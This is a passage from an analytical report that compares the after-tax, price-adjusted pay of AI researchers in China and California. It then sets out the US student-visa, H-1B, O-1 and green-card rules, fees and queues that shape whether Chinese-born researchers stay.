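To buy the same things in China, this person needs 62% of $247,000 after tax, or about $153,000 (1.06 million yuan). That requires a Chinese salary of about 1.59 million yuan, or $230,000. Tax and social insurance take 33% of that salary. Social insurance makes up about 45,000 yuan of the deductions and stops rising once a salary passes a ceiling. In the formula, this is $400,000 × 0.62 ÷ 0.67 × 0.62, where the first 0.62 is the share of the salary left after American tax, 0.67 is the share left after Chinese deductions, and the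 second 0.62 is the price level. A researcher who spends all their take-home pay could accept a 42% cut in gross pay and live equally well.

Almost all of that comes from prices, because a single person earning $400,000 pays about 38% in tax in either China or California. China's top income tax rate is 45%, against 37% for the US federal tax, and it begins at a taxable income of 960,000 yuan (about $139,000), against $640,600 for a single person in the US. California's own taxes make up the difference.

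Very high salaries are taxed less in China than in California, even without a rebate. California's income tax rises to 13.3% above $1 million, and federal Medicare and state disability contributions add 3.65% with no income cap. With federal income tax, the top rate is about 54%, nine points higher than China's. Someone with a cash salary of $10 million pays about 53% of it in tax in California and 45% in China.

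At lower salaries, marriage can reverse the result. American couples can file jointly, which lowers their tax if one of them earns nearly all the income, whereas China taxes each person separately. If the researcher on $400,000 has a spouse with no income, the Californian tax rate falls from 38% to about 31%, and the matching Chinese salary rises from $230,000 to about $260,000. China's deductions for children and elderly parents are small relative to a salary of this size.

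The price level matters more than any of these tax details. American prices have risen much faster than Chinese prices since 2021, so a ratio of 0.5 may be more accurate than 0.62, which would lower the matching salary to about $176,000. But the World Bank compares whole countries, while researchers move between particular cities. A family that wants an international school, imported goods and a central flat in Shanghai might face prices at 80% of the American level and would need $311,000 to match. Someone who mainly wants household help and restaurant meals would need much less. The headhunters said adjusted pay is higher in China, but they did not say what spending they assumed.

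### Savings and shares

Low prices make a salary go further only when its owner spends it. A dollar of savings invested in an index fund buys the same shares from Beijing as from Palo Alto. If a researcher saves part of the take-home pay, the price correction should apply only to the rest. The price level in the formula then becomes:

share spent × Chinese price level + share saved

For someone who saves half, this is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5, or 0.81. For someone who saves 90%, it is 0.96, so low prices give almost no advantage.

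| | $400,000 in California | $10 million in California |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and contributions in California | 38% | 53% |
| Tax and contributions on the same salary in China | 38% | 45% |
| Matching Chinese salary if the researcher spends everything | $230,000 | $5.2 million |
| Matching Chinese salary if the researcher saves half | $315,000 | $6.8 million |
| Matching Chinese salary if the researcher saves 90% | $384,000 | $8.1 million |

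To match a US salary of $400,000, a Chinese employer would realistically have to pay a mid-career researcher between $230,000 and $315,000, since few people at that level save 90% of their take-home pay. Matching $10 million would take close to $8 million, since few people spend everything they take home at that level. Adjusting for living costs greatly reduces the pay the mid-career researcher needs but hardly changes the amount for the highly paid one, whose remaining advantage comes from tax.

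The value of savings depends partly on local prices, because people save in order to spend later. Savings buy more for a returnee who plans to retire in Chengdu, where prices are low, than for one who wants an expensive flat in Beijing. China also limits each citizen to buying $50,000 of foreign currency a year, so for a returnee who might want to leave again, savings in yuan are worth somewhat less than the official exchange rate suggests.

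Stock complicates the comparison more. Shares in a private company are worth only what their owner can eventually sell them for. The employee has to stay long enough to own the shares, the company has to allow a sale, and a buyer has to pay the expected price. The employee then pays tax. NDTV Profit reports that most stock units at Anthropic required four years of service as well as the public listing. Someone who left for China after two years would give up roughly half of such an award.

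Anthropic's share price shows how much money an employee could give up by leaving early. In April 2026, Anthropic completed an offer that let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell shares at $25.91 each. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts the offer's total at about $4.66 billion. In November, the company set its listing price at $83. At that price, its staff's stock units and options had a gross value of $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). An employee who sold all their shares in April before returning to China would have received less than a third of the November price.

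The average of $43.9 million is before tax and the cost of exercising options, and amounts vary enormously between employees. Staff also can't sell all their shares at once. International Business Times UK describes rules that let certain holders transfer up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results.

Stock also makes a single year's pay a poor guide to what someone would lose by taking another job. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received $720,250 in 2025, nearly all of it salary. But Financial Express reports that Rao had received 14 million options in 2024, with an exercise price of $1.30. At $83 a share, that grant would be worth over $1.1 billion before tax.

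Chinese equity carries the same risks. ByteDance announces an internal price for Doubao shares, but employees can get that price only if the company will pay it when they want to cash out. UBTech's shares trade in Hong Kong, so a chief scientist could sell them once they vest, but by early April 2026 they had fallen 35% from their February peak. Researchers who leave early are also likely to collect only a small part of a package that pays out over several years. Pang Tianyu, a researcher whom Tencent hired from Singapore in February 2026, left in less than nine months, according to Chinese media reports that VietTimes cites.

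An unmarried researcher at a private American lab might earn $300,000 in cash and $1.5 million a year in stock, the OpenAI average, and save half of the take-home pay. If the stock proves worthless, a Chinese cash salary of about 1.6 million yuan would match the American job. The matching salary rises to about 5.3 million yuan if the stock is worth half its stated value, and about 8.8 million if it is worth the full amount. The postdoc's offer of 2 million to 3 million yuan exceeds the first figure but falls far short of the other two.

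### Subsidies and tax rebates

The Chinese government began recruiting researchers abroad long before the current competition over AI. Kwan, in *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*, dates the national strategy to the Thousand Talents Plan of 2008 and lists local programmes that compete alongside it, such as Shenzhen's Peacock Plan and Shanghai's Pujiang programme. These programmes affect what an individual offer is worth, but they are so old that they probably didn't cause a sudden rise in returns in 2025, unless governments made them much more generous that year.

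The Qiming Plan, a national programme, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. The Chinese government publishes little about who qualifies. For someone who spends their whole salary, 700,000 yuan buys about as much as $187,000 would in California. That salary could well attract a young professor, particularly one whose American grants are in doubt. A researcher with a company offer of 2 million yuan has little reason to care about the salary but might still want the grants.

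Local governments offer larger sums. Mint reports that Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for "qualified overseas returnees". Under that wording, the city can decide who qualifies. A $700,000 subsidy paid evenly over five years would come to $140,000 a year. If the payments were free of income tax, they would be worth as much as $255,000 in extra salary before tax to someone who pays the 45% rate.

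In Shanghai, the Pudong district offers top young talent in science and technology up to about $14.7 million in project funding. This money pays for research, equipment and staff, so it shouldn't be counted as personal pay, though it could be decisive for someone who wants to run a laboratory or start a company. Another Shanghai district offers a living allowance of up to nearly $300,000, and start-ups there can get free or cheap office space. That programme targets people under 40 with experience overseas, and people with doctorates who have held senior positions in companies abroad, so a 45-year-old engineer without a doctorate probably could not apply. Both figures are maximums, so a typical recipient will get less.

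The most valuable tax break for a salaried researcher is probably the one offered by Shenzhen and the eight other Guangdong cities in the Greater Bay Area. Under a national policy that runs to the end of 2027, these cities refund any income tax a qualifying person pays above 15% of taxable income. With the refund, a researcher who spends all their take-home pay needs a Chinese salary of about $185,000 to match $400,000 in California, compared with $230,000 without it. Shenzhen caps the refund at 5 million yuan a year, so it is a minor benefit for someone earning tens of millions of yuan.

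Many returnees don't qualify for Shenzhen's tax refund. The policy is for high-level or scarce talent from outside mainland China, and Guangdong's rules admit mainland citizens who studied abroad only if they have gained long-term residence in another country. A researcher with a green card could meet this condition, but one who spent eight years in California on temporary visas could not. However, the United States taxes citizens and permanent residents on their worldwide income. Chinese tax at 45% normally gives them enough credit to cancel their US federal income tax. If Shenzhen refunds most of the Chinese tax, the credit shrinks, and the researcher may owe the US government part of the difference until they give up the green card.

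### Why the accounts of pay disagree

The headhunters' claim about top researchers seems to conflict with Miao and Emont's report in The Wall Street Journal that American companies still generally pay much more. Damien Ma of Carnegie China called pay at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

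The adjustment alone could reconcile the first two accounts for mid-career researchers. Suppose a researcher who earns $400,000 in California is offered $270,000 in Beijing. The American salary is nearly 50% higher, which Miao and Emont could fairly call much higher pay. But the Chinese offer is worth more to someone who spends the whole salary, because $230,000 in Beijing would be enough to match it. Someone who saves half would need $315,000, so they would be worse off taking the offer.

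But the headhunters made their claim about top researchers, for whom adjusting for living costs makes the least difference. A very highly paid person who saves most of the money needs roughly 80% of the American salary to be as well off in China, so Chinese companies must offer nearly as much in dollars. Some clients of Allen Sun, the Beijing headhunter, will match or exceed a candidate's current salary. If one matched a $10 million cash salary, the researcher would take home about 18% more in China than in California because of tax alone. Ma's description of two successful companies is consistent with this. If pay there is comparable before adjusting for tax and living costs, it is higher after adjustment for nearly everyone.

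Seniority explains much of the remaining disagreement. Miao and Emont were describing companies in general, and the averages support them. Even for people who spend their whole salary, Maimai's highest average of 60,738 yuan a month buys what about $195,000 a year would buy in California, and the average offer to a graduate AI engineer buys what $50,000 a year would. This fits the headhunters' more modest claim about mid-level researchers, which was about comfort, not earnings.

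Comparing pay before or after tax and living costs still leaves open how to count American stock. None of the three accounts gives figures for individual contracts, so it is unclear whether Sun's clients match a candidate's salary or the whole package. The difference is small at a company that pays mostly in cash or publicly traded shares, but at OpenAI or Anthropic it can be most of the package. The claim that pay is higher in China is most plausible for a senior researcher at a large listed company such as Google who has a top-level Chinese offer. Someone with several years of unvested shares in a successful private lab would probably take a large pay cut by leaving.

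Pay may influence departures more after employees sell their shares than before. Once they have sold, they no longer risk losing the stock by leaving, and they can weigh a Chinese offer against their future earnings alone. For Anthropic's staff, the first large opportunity to sell after the listing comes in early 2027, when the company publishes its annual results.

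## Student status and the H-1B work visa

A researcher can weigh a Chinese salary offer against an American job only while still allowed to work in the United States. When that permission runs out, the researcher has to leave, whatever the American job pays. The rules on student status and work visas determine how often this happens. The US government tried to change almost all of these rules between September 2025 and December 2026, but courts blocked several of the changes and others were still proposals at the end of that period. The most important change to take effect probably made it easier for well-paid AI researchers to stay.

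### From the student visa to a first job

A Chinese student who began a doctorate in machine learning at a Californian university in autumn 2021 and finished in May 2026 would typically have studied on an F-1 visa. The visa requires a place at an approved school, and its holder may stay for as long as the degree takes, provided they study full time and follow the reporting rules. Officials call this "duration of status". After finishing, the student has 60 days to leave, begin another degree or move to another status. A student who drops out without the school's permission gets no grace period.

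In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule to limit each stay by an international student to four years. Gibson (2026) notes in *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas* that most doctoral programmes take five years or more. Many doctoral students would therefore have needed an extension partway through. According to National Law Review's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule for F, J, and I Nonimmigrants* (2026), officials could have refused an extension at their discretion, with no appeal inside DHS. The rule would also have halved the grace period to 30 days.

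DHS said the four-year limit would curb fraud and make it easier to stop people overstaying. Judge F. Dennis Saylor, in Boston, postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to start, and struck it down on 16 November. News India Times' *Judge Blocks DHS Rule Limiting Foreign Students To Four-Year Stays* (2026) quotes his view that the security argument rested on a few anecdotes about incidents the rule would not have prevented. Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge* reports his concern that officials could use discretionary renewals to punish people whose research they disliked. The government may still appeal, but for now doctoral students can stay until they finish.

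To work after graduating, the student needs Optional Practical Training (OPT). The school recommends the student, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) issues a work permit. The permit lasts up to 12 months at each level of education, and science and engineering graduates can get another 24, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). The machine learning graduate can therefore work from about July 2026 to July 2029. For the last two of those years, the employer must use the government's online system for checking workers' status and sign a training plan. A graduate who spends more than 90 days without a job in the first year, or 150 days over all three years, loses student status.

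A less noticed change in August 2026 makes it harder for students to take internships before they graduate. Many AI doctoral students have spent summers at companies on Curricular Practical Training, which schools can approve themselves. Mondaq's *Federal Court Blocks DHS F-1, J-1 Fixed-Period Admission Rule* (2026) reports new guidance that this training must be required of every student on the degree course. An optional summer at an AI lab will usually not qualify. Students can use OPT instead, but any full-time months are deducted from the 12 available after graduation. The guidance also makes it harder to enrol in a new degree course just to keep working after losing the H-1B lottery.

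### How the H-1B lottery works

OPT is useful to employers mostly because it gives them time to win an H-1B. Congress limits new H-1Bs to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university, according to DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025). The job must require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field, a condition AI research easily meets.

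The employer applies for the H-1B on the researcher's behalf. In 2026 registration ran from 4 to 19 March, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*. If the candidate is selected, the employer has about three months to file a full petition, and the job can begin on 1 October at the earliest. For a graduate already in the country, the employer normally requests a change of status in the same petition, so the graduate doesn't have to go abroad for a visa. H-1B status usually lasts three years and can be renewed for three more, with exceptions to the six-year limit for people well advanced towards a green card.

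An employer whose candidate loses must wait for the next year's registration. An employer can register the graduate in this example in March of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If only the third attempt succeeds, OPT will end in July, before the H-1B job can begin in October, but a provision called the cap gap normally extends student status and permission to work until then. If all three attempts fail, the graduate has 60 days after OPT ends to leave or find another status.

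A large company can move a researcher who loses the H-1B lottery to its office in London or Toronto, so losing doesn't necessarily mean going to China. Still, most of the people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who had left American institutions were in China, so it is the most likely destination. Their study doesn't establish how many left because of visa problems.

### What wage weighting does to the odds

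Until 2025, the H-1B lottery selected people at random, regardless of pay. According to H1B Signal, a small website that tracks the programme, the last random draw selected 118,660 of 336,153 people, or 35%, up from about 29% a year earlier. In a December 2025 rule, DHS replaced the random draw with a method that takes pay into account. USCIS first used the new method in March 2026, for jobs starting in fiscal 2027.

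The Labor Department divides pay for each occupation in each area into four levels. The levels currently begin at the 17th, 34th, 50th and 67th percentiles of local pay, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). A candidate gets one entry in the draw for a Level I salary, two for Level II, three for Level III and four for Level IV, but can win only one place.

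Suppose two graduates take research jobs in the same city. One is offered a salary at the 20th percentile for the occupation and gets one entry. The other is offered a salary at the 70th percentile and gets four. DHS projected a 15.3% chance for the first and 61.2% for the second, in figures that the immigration firm Manifest Law compares with its own clients' results. If those odds held for three years, the chance of winning at least once would be:

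lower-paid graduate: 1 − (1 − 0.153)³ = 39%

higher-paid graduate: 1 − (1 − 0.612)³ = 94%

Each graduate would have had a 73% chance of being selected at least once in three random draws at 35%. The change cuts the lower-paid graduate's chance nearly in half and leaves the higher-paid graduate with only a small risk of never being selected.

| Wage level | Entries | DHS projection for one draw | Manifest Law's clients, 2026 | Three draws at the projected odds |
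|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15.3% | 24.5% | 39% |
| II | 2 | 30.6% | 50.0% | 67% |
| III | 3 | 45.9% | 69.2% | 84% |
| IV | 4 | 61.2% | 65.2% | 94% |

DHS's projections are simple multiples of 15.3%, so they overstate how much extra entries help, because a second winning entry adds nothing. If each entry has a 24.5% chance, as it did for Manifest Law's Level I clients, four entries give 1 − (1 − 0.245)⁴, or about 68%, rather than the 98% that multiplying by four would give. That is close to the 65.2% its Level IV clients achieved. Level III clients did slightly better than Level IV, probably by luck, and one firm's clients may not be typical.

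The odds were probably better than DHS projected, because registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600. Those figures come from SHRM, an association for human resources staff, which also reports that 71.5% of the people selected had advanced degrees from American universities, up from 57%, and that only 17.7% were at the lowest wage level. People with American doctorates have a further advantage that the projections by wage level don't show. They are considered first for the 65,000 general places and, if they miss those, for the 20,000 reserved ones.

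Well-paid AI researchers therefore gain from the new system. Even at Level II, the projected odds are about the same as in the random draw for fiscal 2025, so only people at Level I clearly lose. New graduates don't have to start at Level I. Greenberg Traurig notes that the number of entries depends on the salary, so a company can offer a junior researcher Level IV pay and get four entries. But Level IV pay starts at the 67th percentile for the occupation and area, which is high in Silicon Valley.

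Start-ups are at a disadvantage because stock generally doesn't count towards the wage unless its value is guaranteed. A researcher with a modest salary and a large grant of shares could be richer than a researcher at Google and still have fewer entries. Some commenters objected to the DHS rule's effect on such mixed pay, but DHS adopted the rule without changes.

The wage levels may soon rise. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed moving them to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles, and the final version had reached the last stage of government review by 9 November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). If the department keeps those numbers, the graduate at the 70th percentile will drop from four entries to three. Many competitors will lose entries too, so that graduate's odds will fall by less than a quarter. The graduate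 at the 20th percentile will earn less than the H-1B minimum and will need a raise to enter the lottery.

### Universities and the O-1

Universities, their affiliated nonprofits, and nonprofit or government research organisations are exempt from the yearly H-1B limit, so they can petition for the visa at any time without a lottery. More than half of the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States were at universities. The exemption depends on the job, so a postdoc who moves from Stanford to OpenAI has to go through the lottery unless they have already been counted under the limit.

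Top researchers at companies can avoid the lottery with an O-1, a temporary visa for people with extraordinary ability. The employer files the same petition form as for an H-1B, as El Cronista's *Trump administration updates USCIS form* (2026) explains, but the O-1 has no yearly limit or wage levels. The candidate needs either a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, which include published research, original contributions of major significance, judging other people's work, an essential role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. An AI researcher who has widely cited papers, reviews for NeurIPS and earns a large salary may have four or five of these. An official must still decide whether the whole record puts the person near the top of the field.

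USCIS initially grants an O-1 for up to three years and can renew it, usually a year at a time, with no overall limit. If USCIS refuses, the employer can try again with better evidence or enter the person in the H-1B lottery. Someone as senior as Wu Yonghui was at Google DeepMind would be a strong O-1 candidate, so the H-1B lottery is an unlikely reason for a researcher at that level to leave. The O-1 is less useful to a new graduate with two good papers.

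### The $100,000 fee

President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions in Proclamation 10973, signed on 19 September 2025. Employers normally pay between $2,000 and $5,000 for an H-1B, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026). The new payment got worldwide attention, and much of the coverage made it sound as though employers would have to pay $100,000 for every foreign graduate they hired.

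The H-1B fee mainly covered workers abroad who needed a visa from a consulate. It generally didn't apply to ordinary renewals or to people already in the United States who changed from F-1 student status to H-1B, so it missed most Chinese graduates of American universities. But graduates who left the country while their change of status was pending would normally abandon the request, and could then owe the fee.

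The $100,000 fee did apply to a researcher whom an American company wanted to hire from Beijing. That could include a returnee who wanted to go back to the United States but no longer held a valid H-1B visa. The fee therefore gave someone in California a reason not to try China for two years, because coming back would be more expensive. Universities had no general exemption, according to the American Institute of Physics, so a lab that wanted a postdoc from Tsinghua might also have had to pay.

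Twenty states sued over the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in Massachusetts that the fee was a tax, which the president could not impose without authorisation from Congress, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports. The government appealed three days later, and in July the appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the appeal was pending. Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) says the appeals court upheld Sorokin's decision, but the court had not yet decided the appeal.

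The proclamation was due to expire in September, but on the 18th Trump extended it to 21 September 2027 with Proclamation 11069, even though the government couldn't collect the fee. Twelve days later, a federal court in California also blocked the fee in a case brought by employers, unions, schools, healthcare providers and religious groups. According to National Law Review (2026), the California order lasts until the agencies go through formal rulemaking. The fee was still blocked on 4 December. USCIS says DHS intends to collect it if the courts allow, so employers planning to hire from China still have to take it into account.

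### The fees that would reach graduates

In August 2026 DHS proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would also apply to people already in the country. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (DHS, 2026) would impose it on every petition under the yearly limit, including changes of status, as Cardman (2026) notes in *$103,265 Fee Planned for All Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*. The graduate in California would be covered, but a university hire would not. If the courts revived the $100,000 payment as well, an employer hiring from abroad could owe both.

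DHS calculated the fee by dividing $8.78 billion in government immigration costs by 85,000 petitions. Employers would pay when they file, so they would owe nothing for candidates who lose the lottery. Spread over six years, the fee comes to about $17,000 a year. That is 14% of salary for an engineer on $120,000 but only 4% for a researcher on $400,000, which an AI company competing for scarce researchers would probably pay. If the fee deters lower-paying employers, the remaining candidates will have better odds in the lottery.

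The public comment period closed in September, and DHS had not issued a final rule by early December. Nobody was paying the fee, and businesses could challenge it in court if DHS adopted it.

A second proposal, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published on 8 October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one. The two-year science extension counts as a later period, so three years of work after graduation would cost $100,000. If a doctoral student also used OPT for a summer internship, the total would be $130,000. The August guidance on internships makes this use of OPT more likely.

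The school would have to pay before recommending the student, and DHS accepts that schools may pass the cost on to students or employers. A graduate might therefore need to find someone to cover $70,000 before being allowed to work. A leading AI lab could pay that for a person it badly wanted, but a start-up might not, and a student still looking for a job would have no employer to ask. If both proposals became final, the usual route from graduation to an H-1B would cost $203,265 on top of existing fees.

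The Presidents' Alliance, a coalition representing nearly 600 colleges and universities, told DHS that new OPT participation could fall by 79% if schools had to pay the full $100,000. Hindustan Times' *$100,000 OPT fees could shut international students out of post-study work* also reports that the coalition cited a survey in which 69% of 734 current and former international students said they probably or definitely wouldn't have enrolled under such fees. The respondents may have exaggerated, since they were answering a hypothetical question about a fee they disliked, and the coalition was arguing against the proposal. Even a much smaller reaction would reduce the number of Chinese students who come to the United States.

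The comment period for the OPT fees ended on 9 November, and the fees were not in force in early December. According to El Cronista's *F-1 students could face a $70,000 fee to work in the US* (2026), a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication and would apply to students whose schools first recommend them for OPT on or after that date. Someone who graduated in May 2026 and is already on OPT should avoid both charges, including the one for the extension. A student graduating in 2027 could have to pay the full amount.

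### The administration's case and the employers' reply

DHS argues that Congress created the H-1B for highly skilled workers and limited the numbers because too much foreign labour could hold down everyone's wages. It says weighting the draw by salary serves that purpose better than a random draw, which gave low-paid and well-paid jobs the same chance. The department also says that employers hire graduates through OPT to avoid the H-1B's yearly limit, fees and wage requirements, and that it has found schools and employers running fraudulent schemes.

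The White House makes a similar argument for the $100,000 payment. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) quotes White House figures, including a 92% fall in registrations by the largest IT outsourcing companies since the 2025 proclamation. That is good evidence that companies which rely on cheaper labour have pulled back. It doesn't establish how much the fee contributed, because the same lottery season was the first to use wage weighting, and it doesn't show that American wages rose.

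The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects most strongly to the flat fees. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, Shen (2026) writes that the Chamber shares the aim of removing fraud, but calls the OPT charge a "prohibitive tax" on students, schools and employers who have mostly done nothing wrong. Shen argues that the law lets DHS recover the cost of its services, and that the fees are unrelated to the cost of running OPT. Business groups say the H-1B fills real shortages. Pavithran reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large H-1B users expanding in India as the rules change.

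The Chamber has a good point about fraud, since a flat fee charges an honest lab as much as a dishonest employer. But the employers' argument is weaker for the best-paid AI researchers than for almost anyone else, because their employers can afford the fees and the weighted lottery already favours these researchers. New graduates at start-ups and those who need time to find a job have the most to lose.

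The table covers holders of temporary visas. It leaves out green cards and the security checks aimed at Chinese nationals. A researcher with an O-1 visa avoids the H-1B lottery and both H-1B fees.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Graduate in the US joining a company | Graduate in the US joining a university | Company recruit living in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage-weighted lottery | In force | Yes | No | Yes |
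| $100,000 H-1B payment | Blocked | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, without a valid H-1B visa |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed | Yes | No | Yes, if under the yearly limit |
| OPT fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | Proposed | Yes, if using OPT | Yes, if using OPT | No |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Struck down | Only while a student | Only while a student | No |

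## Green cards, visa renewal and security checks on Chinese nationals

A researcher on an H-1B or O-1 visa needs a green card to stay permanently, and someone born in mainland China usually waits years for one, however good the job. The wait keeps people on temporary visas, which leave them vulnerable to layoffs, delayed renewals and policy changes, though the wait itself rarely forces anyone to leave.

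### Which green cards AI researchers apply for

Most AI researchers who apply through work use one of two categories. The first, EB-1, includes people of "extraordinary ability" (EB-1A) and "outstanding" professors and researchers (EB-1B). An EB-1A candidate can apply without an employer and faces a test much like the O-1's, but must meet three of ten criteria instead of three of eight. An EB-1B candidate needs an international reputation, at least three years of research or teaching experience, and an offer of a permanent job from a university or a company with a research staff.

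EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Normally the employer must first advertise the job and show the Labor Department that no qualified American worker is available, a step called labor certification. Researchers can skip this step and apply without an employer by asking for a national interest waiver. They must show that their work has national importance, that they are well placed to carry it forward, and that waiving the usual requirements would benefit the country.

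USCIS now refuses many more petitions for national interest waivers and EB-1A green cards. National Law Review's *What Recent USCIS Data Means for EB-2 NIW, EB-1A Petitioners* (2026) reports that the approval rate for national interest waivers fell from about 96% in fiscal 2022 to 55% in fiscal 2025. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, it was 36%. EB-1A approvals averaged 67% in fiscal 2025. IBTimes UK's *Rejections Surge for Melania Trump's 'Einstein Visa' Category* (2026), citing federal figures that The Washington Post obtained, reports that the EB-1A approval rate fell from 75% near the end of the Biden presidency to 32% by mid-2026.

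The number of people approved also fell, from almost 8,900 in nine months to about 5,200 in the same months two years later. An increase in weak petitions would lower the approval rate but not the number of approvals, so either officials have become stricter or fewer strong candidates are applying. Immigration lawyers blame officials, who they say increasingly rely on their own judgement of talent even when a candidate meets the criteria. James Hollis, a lawyer in Memphis, described the refusal of a technology entrepreneur who had raised more than $60 million, and said officials were "absolutely annihilating" AI entrepreneurs. The Post could not establish whether the administration had ordered officials to be stricter.

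In January 2026 a federal judge in Nebraska ordered USCIS to approve an EB-1A petition after the agency conceded that the candidate met five of the ten criteria, but the decision applies only to that case. The O-1 approval rate stayed above 90% throughout fiscal 2025. A researcher can therefore convince USCIS of their extraordinary ability when applying for a three-year work visa but not when applying for a green card.

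### How the queue forms

An approved petition only gives the researcher a place in the queue for a green card. Congress guarantees at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and more can be available when family categories leave some unused. The U.S. Department of State's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) for September put the fiscal 2026 total at 186,317. EB-1 and EB-2 each get 28.6% of that total, and people born in any one country can normally get no more than 7% of the combined family and employment total.

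If we apply the 7% to each category, China's share of EB-1 in fiscal 2026 was 186,317 × 0.286 × 0.07, or about 3,700 green cards. Spouses and children count toward that total, so if each worker brings one family member on average, there are places for fewer than 1,900 workers across all professions, including chemists, surgeons and multinational managers. China can get more when other countries leave places unused, but those go to the people who have waited longest, many of whom were born in India.

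The limit depends on birthplace, so a researcher born in Wuhan who has become a Canadian citizen still counts against China's share. An applicant can use a spouse's country of birth instead, so the same researcher could join the shorter South Korean line if his wife was born in Seoul.

Each applicant's place in the queue depends on a priority date, normally the day the employer applied for labor certification or, if none is needed, the day USCIS received the petition. Every month the State Department publishes a cutoff date for each category and country, and only people with earlier priority dates can receive a green card. A category with no queue is "current". Applicants generally keep the priority date from an approved petition when they file in another category, so a researcher who joined the EB-2 queue in 2022 and later qualifies for EB-1 keeps the 2022 date. Applicants can't keep a date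 from a refused petition, so the falling approval rates do more harm to those born in China, who face longer queues, than to those born in France.

### Working out the wait

The law firm Hunton's summary, *December 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026), lists cutoff dates for China of 1 August 2023 in EB-1 and 1 October 2021 in EB-2. Applicants now reaching the front of the queue have waited three years and four months in EB-1 and five years and two months in EB-2.

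Someone who joins the queue today will probably wait longer, because the cutoffs advance more slowly than the calendar. A year earlier they stood at 22 January 2023 and 1 June 2021, according to UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025). In 12 months the EB-1 queue moved forward by a little over six months and the EB-2 queue by four. A rough forecast is:

expected wait = present length of the queue ÷ months cleared per month

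For EB-1 this is 40 ÷ 0.52, or about 76 months. For EB-2 it is 62 ÷ 0.33, or about 186 months.

| Category and birthplace | Cutoff in December 2025 | Cutoff in December 2026 | Time waited by people now at the front | Wait for someone joining now, at the past year's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, mainland China | 22 January 2023 | 1 August 2023 | 3 years 4 months | about 6 years |
| EB-1, most other countries | None | None | None | None |
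| EB-2, mainland China | 1 June 2021 | 1 October 2021 | 5 years 2 months | about 15 years |
| EB-2, most other countries | 1 February 2024 | 1 April 2025 | 1 year 8 months | about 1½ years |

A researcher born in Germany who wins an EB-1 petition can apply for a green card at once, while a colleague born in Chengdu with the same doctorate, employer and publications may have to wait until 2033.

The forecasts are uncertain, especially the 15-year one. They assume that one year's pace will continue and that applicants are spread evenly through the queue, but people also leave it by moving to EB-1, marrying or going home. For fiscal 2027, the State Department is working from the legal minimum of 140,000 green cards, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos advierte que algunas visas de inmigrante podrían agotarse* (2026). If the final number is no higher, the supply will be a quarter smaller than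 in 2026. If the queues moved a quarter more slowly as a result, the wait would be about eight and a half years for EB-1 and about 20 for EB-2.

Cutoffs can also move backwards. EB-2 was current for most countries in September 2026, but in October the cutoff was January 2025. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases August 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reports a State Department warning over the summer that China's EB-2 cutoff might move back or the category might close. By December, China's cutoff was slightly later than in September, but the department has repeated the warning for 2027. The administration's restrictions on other immigrants may have helped Chinese applicants in the meantime. The department says it issued fewer immigrant visas in 2026, partly because of the president's policies, and moved the cutoffs forward to avoid leaving visas unused.

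EB-3, the category for skilled workers and professionals, is currently a little faster than EB-2 for people born in China, with a cutoff date of 22 January 2022. A researcher with a doctorate can gain a few months if their employer agrees to file under EB-3, which requires lower qualifications.

### What people give up while they wait

Workers with an approved petition can renew an H-1B beyond the usual six years, for three years at a time, while they wait for a green card. A researcher in the EB-2 queue could in principle work in California for 15 years without one.

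While waiting for a green card, a researcher depends on having an employer. An H-1B holder who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Meta's layoffs in the spring of 2026 are therefore riskier for a Chinese engineer without a green card than for an American colleague, and they make that engineer easier for Beijing recruiters to attract. Researchers can also change jobs voluntarily, but if their petition rests on labor certification, the new employer usually has to repeat the process. They keep their old priority date. EB-1A and national interest waiver petitions belong to the researcher and carry over to a new job.

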